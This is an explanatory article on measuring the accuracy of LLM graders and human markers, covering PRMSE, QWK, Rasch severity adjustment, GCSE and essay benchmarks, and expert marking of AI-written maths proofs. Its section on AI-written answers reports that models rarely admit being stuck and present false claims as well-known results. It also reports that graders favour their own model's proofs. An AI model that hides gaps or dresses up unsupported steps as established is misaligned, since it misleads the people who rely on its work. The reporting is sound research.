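PRMSE requires enough double-marked answers to estimate σ² well, but not every answer has to be double-marked. Loukina and colleagues found that the number of double-marked answers matters, not their share of the total. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest PRMSE for one grader when the researchers repeated the calculation with different pairs of markers.

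| Correlation between two markers | 100 double-marked answers | 500 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

With 100 answers and inconsistent markers, some PRMSE estimates were about 1.6. A true PRMSE cannot exceed 1, so the sample was too small. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-marked answers, or perhaps 500 if the correlation between markers is above 0.65. Many tests of LLM graders have fewer answers than this in total, so a PRMSE from 200 essays needs a margin of error.

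The answers with two marks must be a random sample. If a team double-marks only the difficult answers, it will overestimate σ², and the grader will look better than it is. If the second marker can see the first mark, the team will underestimate σ², and the grader will look worse than it is. If the second marker in the example had stayed so close to the first that σ² appeared to be 1 instead of 3, the PRMSE would have been 1 − 3.5/8 = 0.56.

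The method also assumes that the size of marker error doesn't depend on the answer. This is rarely quite true, since some answers are harder to mark than others. Loukina and colleagues leave the effect of this to future research.

PRMSE comes from educational testing, and studies of LLM graders seldom report it. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering*, call this a gap in the research. They tested graders built on Claude and GPT models on answers from Massachusetts state exams, and reported both PRMSE and QWK. Some of the researchers work for the company Colleague AI.

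### How high should PRMSE be?

Casabianca and colleagues looked for a threshold by spoiling the automated marks for one writing question. Before that, the automated marks had a QWK of 0.90 with the human marks and a PRMSE of 0.99. Two human markers correlated at 0.82 on this question, so even a perfect grader would correlate with one marker at about 0.91. The automated grader had almost no room for improvement, which the QWK alone would not have shown.

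They suggest three ranges for PRMSE:

- Below 0.70, a testing organisation should avoid using the automated marks unless it has other evidence for them, such as a correlation with an outside measure of the same skill.
- From 0.70 to about 0.95, the decision depends on how much the marks count towards the total, what the result is used for, and what other evidence there is.
- Above 0.95, there is little room for the grader to reward something that the human markers do not.

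The limit of 0.70 comes partly from a common minimum for the reliability of human marks. That makes some sense, because a human marker's marks have a PRMSE equal to their reliability when they are rescaled to predict the true score as well as possible. A grader with a PRMSE of 0.70 therefore predicts the true score as well as the rescaled marks of a human marker with a reliability of 0.70.

Graders with similar PRMSEs can affect pupils very differently. The generous marks, which changed so many performance levels on the short test, had a PRMSE of 0.66. The marks with some random error had a PRMSE of 0.70 but changed less than half as many levels. Marks that the researchers spread too widely had a PRMSE of 0.68 and changed hardly more levels than the original marks. Researchers should therefore report the average difference alongside PRMSE. The thresholds are also based on a single question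 in one English language test, as Casabianca and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper also reports a question for which the automated marks had a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. It concludes that rules of thumb for other statistics don't necessarily apply to PRMSE, but it doesn't explain the gap, and marker error cannot be the reason. If the grader's marks and the human marks have the same average and spread, a QWK of 0.86 means that the average squared difference between them is 28% of the variance of the human marks. The proportional reduction in squared error is then 0.72 before any correction for marker error, and the correction can only raise it. Even if the spreads differ, the paper's own formulas imply that marks with a PRMSE of 0.25 cannot have a QWK above about 0.83. The two figures probably come from different sets of marks, or one is a mistake. A researcher who finds such a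 gap should check the data before drawing conclusions about the grader.

### Models that agree with examiners more than examiners do

*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) provides an unusually large set of 32,534 students' answers to 328 mock GCSE questions. Two qualified examiners marked each answer independently. The students typed most of their answers, but 15%, and 44% of those in maths, include handwriting or drawing on a screen.

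The researchers gave each model the question, the mark scheme, the answer, an image of any handwriting, and a one-line instruction to mark the answer. They ran the models at the lowest available reasoning setting. For each question, they calculated the model's QWK with each examiner and averaged the two values. They then averaged across questions, weighting each by its maximum mark, and did the same for the QWK between the two examiners.

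| Subject | Answers | Best model | Model with an examiner | Examiners with each other | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | 899 | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Maths | 6,013 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Science | 25,622 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

(The science figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding.) In all three subjects, the best model agreed with an examiner more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. In maths and science, most of the models did about as well as a second examiner, and small, cheap models often did as well as large ones. In English, the models differed mainly in how harshly they marked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to neutral.

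All three researchers work for Medly AI, which sells students an AI tutor that marks their GCSE and A-level work, so the company benefits from a favourable result. The questions come from its own mock exams, which only imitate official papers. The company has released part of the data, so outsiders can check some of the work. Fox and colleagues also chose the best model in each subject using the same answers on which they report its score, so some of its lead may be luck. This matters most in English, which had only eight questions.

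A model agrees with examiners more than they agree with each other when its marks follow the true score more closely than a single examiner's do. The attenuation formula explains why. Random errors by both examiners lower their correlation with each other, r. The model's correlation with an examiner, Cor(M, T) × √r, is lowered by that examiner's errors and the model's own. It is higher than r when Cor(M, T), the model's correlation with the true score, is greater than √r, which is an examiner's correlation with the true score.

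If QWK is treated as a correlation, the best model's correlation with the true score in English is 0.75/√0.65, or about 0.93. The table gives the same calculation for all three subjects. Its last column uses the Spearman–Brown formula to show how many examiners' marks would have to be averaged to match the model's correlation with the true score.

| Subject | Correlation needed to overtake examiners | Best model's estimated correlation | Equivalent number of examiners |
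|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | 0.81 | 0.93 | 3.5 |
| Maths | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| Science | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.7 |

The model's lead over human agreement is five times as large in English as in maths, but its estimated correlation with the true score is about the same in both. Most of the difference between the leads comes from the examiners, who agreed much less in English. If better-trained examiners had correlated with each other at 0.85 on the English answers, the same model would have correlated with them at about 0.86, a lead of only 0.01.

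The number of equivalent examiners in English is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.5 to 13 as the model's lead varies over its 95% interval, with the examiners' agreement held at 0.65.

These calculations rest on several assumptions. QWK is close to a correlation only if the two sets of marks have similar averages and spreads, and averaging QWKs over many questions makes the result less exact. Most importantly, the errors must be independent, so the two examiners must not have conferred and the model must not have learned from their marks. Such learning is unlikely here because Fox and colleagues used a general instruction.

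Examiners can also share an error without conferring, for instance because they had the same training. If the model doesn't make that error, the examiners' agreement rises more than the model's does, and the model looks worse than it is. If the model makes it too, say because all three reward length, every figure in the table rises and the problem can't be detected from any of them. The 0.93 is therefore an estimate of how closely the model follows the marks that examiners like these would give on average. It is good evidence that the model is more consistent than one examiner, but it doesn't show that the model would agree with a principal examiner's ruling.

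Machines also exceeded human agreement before the latest language models. Uto trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the ASAP essays. On the first set, its QWK with the two markers' average was 0.80, compared with 0.72 between the markers. The formula shows that human agreement was never the upper limit, although *Counting on Consensus* (2026) says that results from language models challenge a long-held assumption that it is.

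Part of that lead comes from using the average mark as the reference, because it is steadier than one marker's marks. Uto calculates that a grader as accurate as one marker would get 0.78 against the average, and a perfect grader 0.92. So BERT was slightly better than one marker on this set, but on three of the eight sets it agreed with the reference less well than human markers agreed with each other. Fox and colleagues avoided this unfairness by comparing their models with one examiner at a time.

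### Why a perfect grader seems to avoid extreme marks

Marker error also affects which marks a grader seems to get wrong. Suppose one person has marked a large pile of essays out of 100, with an average of 60 and a reliability of 0.65. An essay marked 75 might have a true score of 70 that the marker overestimated, or a true score of 80 that the marker underestimated. Essays with a true score of 70 are more common than those with 80, so overestimation is the likelier explanation. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, the expected true score is:

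average + r × (mark − average)

The average true score is 60 + 0.65 × 15 = 69.75, or about 70, for essays marked 75, and 60 − 0.65 × 10 = 53.5 for essays marked 50. Because of this regression to the mean, a perfect grader, which gave every essay its true score, would on average be about 5 marks below the human marker on the essays marked 75 and 3.5 above on those marked 50. A researcher who took the human marks as correct would conclude that the grader was too harsh on good work, too lenient on weak work and avoided extreme marks.

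A second marker makes it possible to check whether the grader is compressing the scale. Among the essays that the first marker gave 75, an independent second marker's marks would also average about 70. The grader is compressing the scale if its marks for these essays average 65, but not if they average 70. Nobody can run this check on OpRaise's university essays, which have only one human mark each.

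Real graders compress marks, though probably less than a simple comparison with human scores suggests. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 models with downloadable weights mark 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0 on a scale from 1 to 6. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. The average human score was 2.94, and the QWK between two human markers on this collection is 0.745. If that is also the reliability of the scores, a perfect grader would average about 5.2 on the essays scored 6 and 1.5 on those scored 1, so regression to the mean would account for about two-fifths of the gap at each end and compression by the models for the rest. The figure for the top score is less certain, because only ten essays had received a 6.

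The overall spread of the marks supports the same conclusion. The median model's marks had a standard deviation 0.62 times that of the human scores. A perfect grader's marks would have a standard deviation 0.86 (√0.745) times that of the human scores, because true scores vary less than single marks do.

If a developer stretches compressed marks until their spread matches that of the human marks, QWK can rise even as the marks become less accurate. When one marker's marks have a reliability of 0.65, a perfect grader has a QWK of about 0.79 with that marker. Stretching the grader's marks raises this to 0.81, but an essay with a true score of 70 now gets 72, and PRMSE falls from 1 to 0.94. QWK rises because the stretched marks have as wide a spread as the human marks, even though part of that spread is error.

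There is still a case for stretching the model's marks if people mark some candidates' essays and the model marks the rest. Suppose the two groups of essays are equally good, the human marks have an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and a first-class mark starts at 70. About 16% of the essays that people mark will get a first, but only 11% of those that the perfect grader marks.

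## What if all the markers make the same mistake?

Averaging several people's marks removes much of their random error, but it cannot remove a mistake they all make. Suppose markers' random errors on an essay have a standard deviation of 2 marks, and every marker also takes off a mark for bad spelling, which the rubric doesn't mention. With 100 markers, the random error in the average falls to about 0.2 of a mark, but the average is still one mark too low. An error like this, which recurs in the same direction, is called systematic. If all qualified markers share it, it is part of the true score too, so PRMSE can't reveal it either.

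### Common systematic errors

Differences in severity largely cancel out when many markers mark every answer, but other systematic errors may remain. The halo effect can occur within a single essay, when a marker's opinion of one quality influences the marks for others. For example, a marker who admires a pupil's vocabulary may also give the essay a high mark for organisation. Some markers avoid extreme marks, which makes excellent and poor work look more alike than it is. Markers may also reward features that the rubric doesn't mention, such as length or good spelling. Training and monitoring can prevent some of these errors, and statistical methods can correct some of the rest.

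### Adjusting a harsh marker's marks

The most widely used method is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It predicts how likely a marker is to give an answer k marks instead of k − 1:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the task − severity of the marker − step k

Pₖ is the probability of k marks, and the step is how hard it is to get from k − 1 marks to k. The logarithm of the odds puts all four quantities on one scale, measured in logits.

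Suppose Markers A and B both mark a batch of answers to a three-mark question. On 37 of the answers, one of them gives 1 and the other gives 2. Marker A gives the lower mark 27 times and Marker B 10 times. The quality of the answer, the difficulty and the step are the same for both markers, so they cancel out, and the model expects the ratio of the two counts to be e^(A's severity − B's severity). The ratio is 2.7, which is about e¹, so Marker A is about one logit more severe. (Software uses all the marks, not just these 37.)

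Marker A alone then marks another pupil's answers to 20 similar questions, giving an average of 1.5. The marks Marker B would have given can be estimated from the quality of the answers. If B's severity and the difficulty are 0, A's severity is 1, and the three steps are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, A's average implies a quality of 1. The table shows how often each marker would give each mark to answers of that quality.

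| Marker | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks | 3 marks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (severity 1) | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 1.5 |
| B (severity 0) | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |

The pupil's adjusted average is 2.1. A pupil with an average of 2.7 from Marker A would gain less, rising to about 2.9, because the maximum mark is 3. Adding 0.6 to every average would give this second pupil an impossible 3.3. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) calls adjusted marks like these "fair averages" and calculates them for language learners' essays from the marks of 12 selected markers.

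The adjustment assumes that Marker A is equally harsh on every pupil, from the first day of marking to the last. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the usual versions of the model for these assumptions. If Marker A was harsh only in the first week, the adjustment would be too small for that week's pupils and too large for the rest.

### Why markers must share some answers

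If Marker A marks one school's answers and Marker B another's, lower marks from A could mean that A is strict or that the first school's answers are worse. Telling these explanations apart requires some answers that both have marked. The link can also be indirect, since A can be compared with C if each shares some answers with B.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) suggest collecting perhaps three to five ratings of each piece of work. They warn that this is not enough if one group of raters never rates any of the same work as the others. For example, four people could mark the same 100 essays but have none in common with the people who marked the other 200.

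Even perfect overlap doesn't help with a bias that every marker shares. Adding one logit to every marker's severity and to every answer's quality leaves all the predicted marks the same, because the two changes cancel out in the formula. The marks therefore can't show whether the markers as a group are too harsh. Software has to set the zero point by convention, often at the markers' average severity, so a severity of 0 means typical, not correct. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one Rasch model to people's ratings of summaries and another to LLMs' ratings. The resulting severities can show which LLM is harshest, but they can't show on their own whether LLMs are harsher than people.

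A shared preference for long answers is just as hard to find, because the model estimates that long answers are better. An experiment can find it by changing something that shouldn't affect the mark. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this with an LLM-based scoring system for a test of skills such as teamwork, in which spelling and style earn no credit. They altered 545 students' responses and had the system score them again from 1 to 5.

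| Change to the response | Average score (originally 3.11) |
|---|---|
| The whole response repeated | 2.82 |
| A summary of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters altered at random | 2.98 |

Repeating the response lowered the score, whereas in an earlier study the same trick raised scores from an older type of system by 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. Only the stock phrase raised scores undeservedly, and only slightly. Walsh and Ivan work for Acuity Insights and developed the system themselves. Other LLM graders may respond differently.

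The same experiment can test human markers. A team could prepare two versions of each essay, one with the spelling corrected, and give each version to randomly chosen markers. If the corrected versions get higher marks and the rubric doesn't mention spelling, the markers share a bias, even if they agree closely with each other.

### Where does the variation in marks come from?

Generalizability theory divides the variation in marks among answers, markers, tasks and combinations of them. It shows which source of error is largest, and therefore whether to spend money on more markers or more questions. If pupils do well on one question and badly on the next, more questions will help most. Unlike the Rasch model, it doesn't adjust individual marks.

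Sunkavalli used both methods to study LLM graders, after fixing the hypotheses and the rules for judging them before the main data collection. Twelve models marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variation in their marks divides up like this:

| Source | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same question | 56.7% |
| Differences in severity between models | 16.7% |
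| Models' different reactions to particular essays | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated runs of one model | 7.8% |
| Differences between questions | 3.5% |
| Models' different reactions to particular questions | 1.0% |

These shares imply that if a randomly chosen model marks each essay once, about 59% of the variation in marks on one question comes from the essays. Averaging three runs of that model raises the figure only to 62%, because the model's severity and its reaction to each essay stay the same across runs. Averaging one run from each of three models raises it to 81%. But the share that comes from essays includes anything the models wrongly agree on, so the 81% measures consistency rather than accuracy.

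### How much do LLM graders differ in severity?

On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli's most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below them. The models' correlations with the human marks, all between 0.47 and 0.56, would not show this 219-point gap. On the four sets of ASAP essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human markers' averages differed by at most 1%. Eleven models will have a wider range than two people, but the models' severities were still 8 to 15 times as spread out as the human pair's.

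Correcting each model's average severity using 100 human-marked essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained because a single correction can't fix mistakes in the human marks or a model's disagreements about particular essays. At a pass mark of 600, the correction cut the share of essays that one harsh model wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%.

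How harshly a model marks can also change when its provider updates it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave marks that were on average 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5's. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays would usually reveal a change of that size.

Sunkavalli's findings on other systematic errors were less clear. The models avoided extreme marks on two of the four ASAP sets, but not on the third, and did the opposite on the fourth. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays and traits, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human markers, although a first comparison had suggested that models showed at least as much halo as trained people. Asking a model to mark each trait separately roughly halved its halo.

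LLMs aren't always harsher than people. *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of marks for school English, found that an LLM's overall severity was similar to a human expert's. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), a study of social media comments, found that nine LLMs gave high ratings for hatefulness more readily than the median person did. To compare LLMs and people on the same scale, the researchers used 70 comments that had more than 200 human ratings each. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings, and estimated only the LLMs' severities and the steps between ratings.

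Sachdeva and Boudol then added a term to the Rasch formula for each combination of LLM and question. Of the 90 terms, 30 differed significantly from zero. The LLMs were quick to call a comment hate speech but generally slow to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence. Another set of terms showed that the LLMs' severity also depended on which group a comment was about. An exam board could test in the same way whether a grader is harsher on some groups of pupils than human markers are. If it is, either the grader or the markers could be biased, since the human marks define the scale.

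### Does adjusting human marks change the results?

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to people's marks instead of a machine's. They used 6,312 ratings from an OpenAI study in which 15 trained people rated summaries of 639 news articles for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale of 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI systems. For summaries rated by two people, the QWK between their ratings was only 0.31 to 0.50, partly because most ratings were near the top of the scale.

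Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stayed close to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could detect this because they let the thresholds between adjacent scores differ for each rater. A rater whose thresholds are far apart rarely gives extreme scores.

Adjusting for severity changed the ranking of the AI systems, which suggests that a developer relying on the raw averages might have chosen a different system. But the evidence that severity caused the change is limited. A simpler model that ignored severity had already swapped the systems in second and third place. The researchers also fitted the Rasch model separately for each system, so comparing the results assumes that the 19 separate scales are equivalent. And nobody knows the correct ranking, so the study can't show that the adjusted one is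 more accurate.

Exam boards may have less to gain from such adjustments. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish cite research finding that large differences in severity are uncommon among the experienced markers that big testing companies employ. A small team of new markers is more likely to produce skewed results, because one harsh marker can affect a large share of the marks.

### Harsh models or lenient markers?

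When nearly all of a grader's errors are in the same direction, random mistakes by the human markers can't be the main reason, since they would put errors on both sides. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026), Rao and Callison-Burch had several automated judges rate six aspects of language from 1 to 5 in 258 ELLIPSE essays by learners of English. One judge, Jev, is a decision model rather than an LLM, so it gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It differed from the human label on most of its ratings, and 99.5% of those errors were below the label. For the three LLMs, 97% to 99.5% of errors were below it.

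Each human label was the average of two people's ratings, rounded up when it fell halfway between two levels. Because 47% of the labels were rounded up, the table also gives each judge's average difference from the unrounded ratings. Decider is a second decision model, which the researchers added in October.

| Judge | Exact agreement with the label | Difference from the label, in levels | Difference from the unrounded average |
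|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 13% | −1.25 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14% | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15% | −1.16 | −0.93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% | −0.77 | −0.54 |
| Decider | 47% | −0.46 | −0.23 |

Rounding explains about a quarter of a level, which is half of Decider's difference but a much smaller share of the others'. Adding one level to all of Jev's ratings would raise its exact agreement from 13% to 50%, close to the 51% between the two human raters. Jev's ratings were therefore consistently stricter rather than random.

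Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters, who were trained on learners' essays, judged "some errors in grammar" by what is normal for learners. The automated judges had only the written levels and instructions that described level 5 as "native-like facility". The pattern across the six aspects fits this explanation. Jev and the LLMs did best on cohesion, where the levels mention features a reader can identify, such as transitional words. They did worst on grammar, where the levels differ mainly in words like "many" and "some". But the wording can't be the only cause, because Decider, which did best on syntax, had the same text and no exemplars, and it came much closer to the human ratings. Its published training sources don't explain why.

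Several experiments could help to separate harsh models from lenient markers:

- Show the judges exemplars for each level, as Rao and Callison-Burch propose. If their ratings of fresh essays then match the human ones, they had probably misunderstood where the levels lie. This wouldn't show that the human standard is right, because the exemplars contain that standard.
- Give the written levels to people who never had the original training. If they rate the essays as low as the models do, the original raters must have been using a convention that the text leaves out.
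- Ask the people responsible for the rubric to rate a random sample without seeing any earlier ratings. If they side with the models, the markers were lenient. If they side with the markers, the models are too harsh.

The last experiment is the most useful, because the standard for level 4 is a choice that depends on what the test is for. If ELLIPSE is meant to compare learners with other learners, the human ratings may be right even though the rubric's wording suggests a stricter standard. The remedy would be to state that comparison in the rubric and add exemplars, not to change the human ratings.

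### What evidence is needed besides agreement?

In the working paper for Ofqual, Williamson argues that a developer should first say how a grader's marks are meant to relate to human marks. The grader might predict human marks, replicate them along with their flaws, complement them by judging some qualities better and others worse, or improve on them. Agreement with human marks, on its own, supports only the claim that the grader predicts them.

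Williamson's argument also applies to good human marks. The case for a grader can usually be only as strong as the evidence that the human marks measure the right thing, and even close agreement with well-supported marks is not enough to make that case. Two people usually disagree because of their individual quirks, but a grader may also treat certain students consistently differently than people do, for instance because it is more sensitive to spelling. Overall agreement can be high despite this if those students are a small part of the cohort.

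Drawing on several existing frameworks, the paper asks for further evidence, including:

- whether the marks relate as expected to other measures of the same skill, and hold up on other questions
- the average difference between the grader's marks and human marks for each group of students, both overall and among students with the same estimated true score
- whether the marks stay the same when the grader repeats the marking, including months later
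- experts' opinions of the marks and of any reasoning that the model writes out
- records of why the developer chose the model and its instructions, and what is known about its training data
- how using the grader affects teaching, students' preparation and public trust.

A grader that avoids extreme marks will be harsh on any group with many strong students. A developer who doesn't compare groups at the same true score could mistake this general fault for prejudice against the group.

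Williamson also points out that a mark alone doesn't show whether a grader ignored the second half of an answer. A simple test would be to replace a strong second half with nonsense and leave the first half unchanged. If the mark stays the same, the grader isn't using the whole answer. Students may also write differently if they know a machine will mark their work, so results from older essays may not carry over. The more the grader's marks count towards a result, the more evidence a board needs, especially if the grader is the only marker.

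### Are human marks the standard anyway?

A developer could reply that human marks are the standard students are held to. If people marked last year's exam and a model marks this year's, both years should be marked to the same standard to be fair, even if it is a little harsh.

This is a good argument about severity. English exam boards set grade boundaries after the marking, so if every script loses two marks, the boundaries can fall by two and nobody's grade changes. Matching the human level of severity then matters more than finding the ideal one, especially if people mark some scripts and a model marks the rest.

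The argument doesn't justify copying a bias that affects only some students. If markers take off marks for spelling when the rubric doesn't mention it, lowering the boundary for everyone won't compensate the poor spellers. Ofqual's rules, as Williamson summarises them, require markers to apply the criteria accurately as well as consistently. The official standard is therefore the criteria, and markers can all agree and still fail to meet it.

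A comparison with human marks can even favour the worse grader. On the badly spelt essay, a grader that followed the rubric would look one mark too generous, while one that penalised the spelling as the markers did would look exactly right.

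## How are reference marks made for answers written by AI models?

Developers also use LLM graders to mark answers written by AI models. In a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, the grader's marks determine which model ranks higher. In training, the marks determine which of its own answers a model learns to imitate. Errors do more harm in training, because a model that gets high marks for convincing but wrong answers learns to write more of them. To find out how good such a grader is, people still have to mark some AI-written answers by hand.

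Much of this work concerns mathematical proofs. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had OpenAI's model o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and experts marked all 464 from 0 to 7. Two LLM graders, one marking out of 7 and the other only calling each proof correct or incorrect, then each picked the proof it rated best for each problem. On the experts' marks, the first grader's picks averaged 4.14 and the second's averaged 2.48, while the best available proofs averaged 4.62.

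### How do AI-written answers differ from students' work?

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) found that AI models working on research-level problems rarely admit to being stuck, whereas a pupil who gets stuck often leaves a gap. A flawed proof often contains just one false claim or convenient assumption, which the model may present as a well-known result. Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, so comparing their answers may not reveal the error.

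*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) gives an example of an error that is easy to miss. The problem concerns four positive numbers for which 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The model correctly states that x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^¼, substitutes this into the condition and concludes that 8(xyzt)^¼ ≥ xyzt. This doesn't follow, because 2(x + y + z + t) being at least as large as both quantities doesn't show which of the two is larger. If the numbers are 20, 1, 1 and 1, the condition holds (46 ≥ 20), but the model's conclusion would mean that 16.9 ≥ 20. The expert gave the proof 0 out of 7, while an LLM grader accepted the step.

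Models also use methods that the rubric's author did not foresee. In one geometry proof, the model used a completely different method from the reference solution and left a necessary condition out of a lemma. The lemma was false as written, but adding the condition repaired it. The expert gave 6 out of 7 and the LLM grader gave 0. Markers need permission to depart from the rubric in such cases, and enough knowledge to do it well. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat the rubric as a detailed reference rather than a rigid checklist.

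Some AI-written proofs start with a failed attempt, then begin again and succeed. Ma and colleagues' experts marked the final argument, but their LLM grader also deducted marks for the early mistakes and sometimes gave a correct proof almost no marks. A rubric for AI-written answers should include a rule for abandoned attempts, because otherwise two experts who agree on the mathematics may still give the same answer different marks.

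A reference set should contain answers from several models, because a grader's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. Ma and colleagues tested graders built on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on proofs by the same three models. Each grader made its largest average error on proofs by its own model, and the Gemini grader gave Gemini's proofs 1.42 marks too many on average. Those proofs weren't unusually hard to mark, since the o3 grader made its smallest error on them.

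The models that write the answers should be strong, because bad proofs are easy to mark. When Ma and colleagues tested their best grader on proofs by two small models, most of which deserved 0, its average error was 0.43 of a mark, compared with 0.93 on the main set. Reference sets may also become less useful as models improve, because a grader that finds the mistakes in a 2025 model's proofs may miss the subtler ones in a current model's.

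### Four projects with similar names

Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, named after the International Mathematical Olympiad, includes IMO-ProofBench, which has 60 problems for models to prove, and IMO-GradingBench, which has 1,000 marked proofs for testing graders. ProofBench, which Ma and colleagues published in October 2025, is a separate set of 435 marked proofs. IMProofBench, by Schmitt and colleagues, has 77 problems that research mathematicians wrote in their own fields.

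*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trojan-Bench, the newest benchmark, which has two parts. In part H, people put errors into correct solutions and experts marked the results. In part S, an AI model wrote flawed solutions to fit marks chosen in advance.

| Set | Answers | Who marked them | Scale | Marked twice | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
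| IMO-GradingBench | 1,000 | experts | 0–7 | not reported | not reported |
| IMO-ProofBench | 840, from 14 public models | experts | 0–7 | not reported | not reported |
| ProofBench | 435, from 3 models | three experts with competition experience | 0–7 | 41% | 87.5% within one mark |
| IMProofBench | answers by 10 models | the author of each problem | 0–3 | answers to 18 problems | 56% exact, 90% within one mark |
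| Trojan-Bench (H) | 48 | two experts | 0–7 | all | 58% exact, 85% within one mark |
| Trojan-Bench (S) | 200 | marks set in advance; experts checked 50 | 0–7 | the 50 checked | 51% exact, 100% within one mark |

It is easier to agree within one mark on the shorter scale. Two people marking at random, using each mark equally often, would do so 63% of the time on the 0 to 3 scale and 34% on the 0 to 7 scale.

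In Luong and colleagues' tests on IMO-GradingBench, the most accurate model, o3, put 54% of the proofs into the right one of four categories: correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. It is hard to tell whether this is a poor result without a figure for how often a second expert would have chosen the same category. The models also had to judge each proof without a reference solution or marking guidelines.

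On IMO-ProofBench, Luong and colleagues gave an LLM grader both of these and compared each model's average mark from the grader with its average from the experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Averaging over 30 problems hides most of the grader's mistakes on individual proofs, so these figures support using the grader to rank models in a benchmark but are much weaker evidence for using it in training, where each mark counts separately.

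### Two experts and an AI's opinion

In Ma and colleagues' study, the two experts marking each proof had the problem, reference solutions, a mark scheme and an optional AI-generated judgement. That judgement could influence both experts, which would raise their agreement with each other and with the AI. They could have recorded a mark before opening it, which would also have shown how often they changed their minds. The experts also worked together in meeting rooms, so their marks may not have been fully independent.

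The experts double-marked all the proofs for problems from 2025 and all those from two of the six competitions, so the proofs with two marks were not a random sample. They double-marked none of the proofs for the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition that supplied a quarter of the problems. The 87.5% therefore does not measure how consistently experts mark Putnam proofs, on which the models scored highest.

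If two marks differed by more than one, the experts discussed the proof. They had to agree on whether it was incorrect (0), made partial progress (1 to 3), was nearly complete (4 to 6) or was fully correct (7). These categories are sensible, but the rule for starting a discussion doesn't match them. Marks of 4 and 6 lead to a discussion even though both experts think the proof is nearly complete, while marks of 6 and 7 don't, even though only one expert has found a flaw. When the main danger is a single hidden error, the second case needs discussion more. A better rule would be to discuss every proof that the experts put in different categories.

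An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote the mark schemes, working from the reference solutions. Experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality, so roughly 22 of the 145 problems have a weaker one. Experts who reviewed early versions complained mainly that many schemes gave marks for merely stating a lemma or formula. They also noticed that the schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution. For one problem, the human-written scheme instead gave credit according to how strong a result students proved.

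The choice of marking scheme affects a grader's measured accuracy. When the o3 grader used the same schemes as the experts, its average error was 0.96 marks. The error rose to 1.16 with a new set that Gemini wrote from the same instructions, and to 1.20 with a set written by o3. ProofBench therefore partly measures how well a grader follows one particular set of schemes, even though the experts were free to depart from them.

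### When the best marker is the person who wrote the question

Very few people can judge an answer to a research-level problem in algebraic geometry, so Schmitt and colleagues have each problem's author mark the answers, from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. The author also makes eight yes-or-no judgements, such as whether the final result is right and whether the logic is faulty. The website labels the answers with letters and reveals which model wrote each one only after the author has marked them all, so a model's reputation can't influence the marks.

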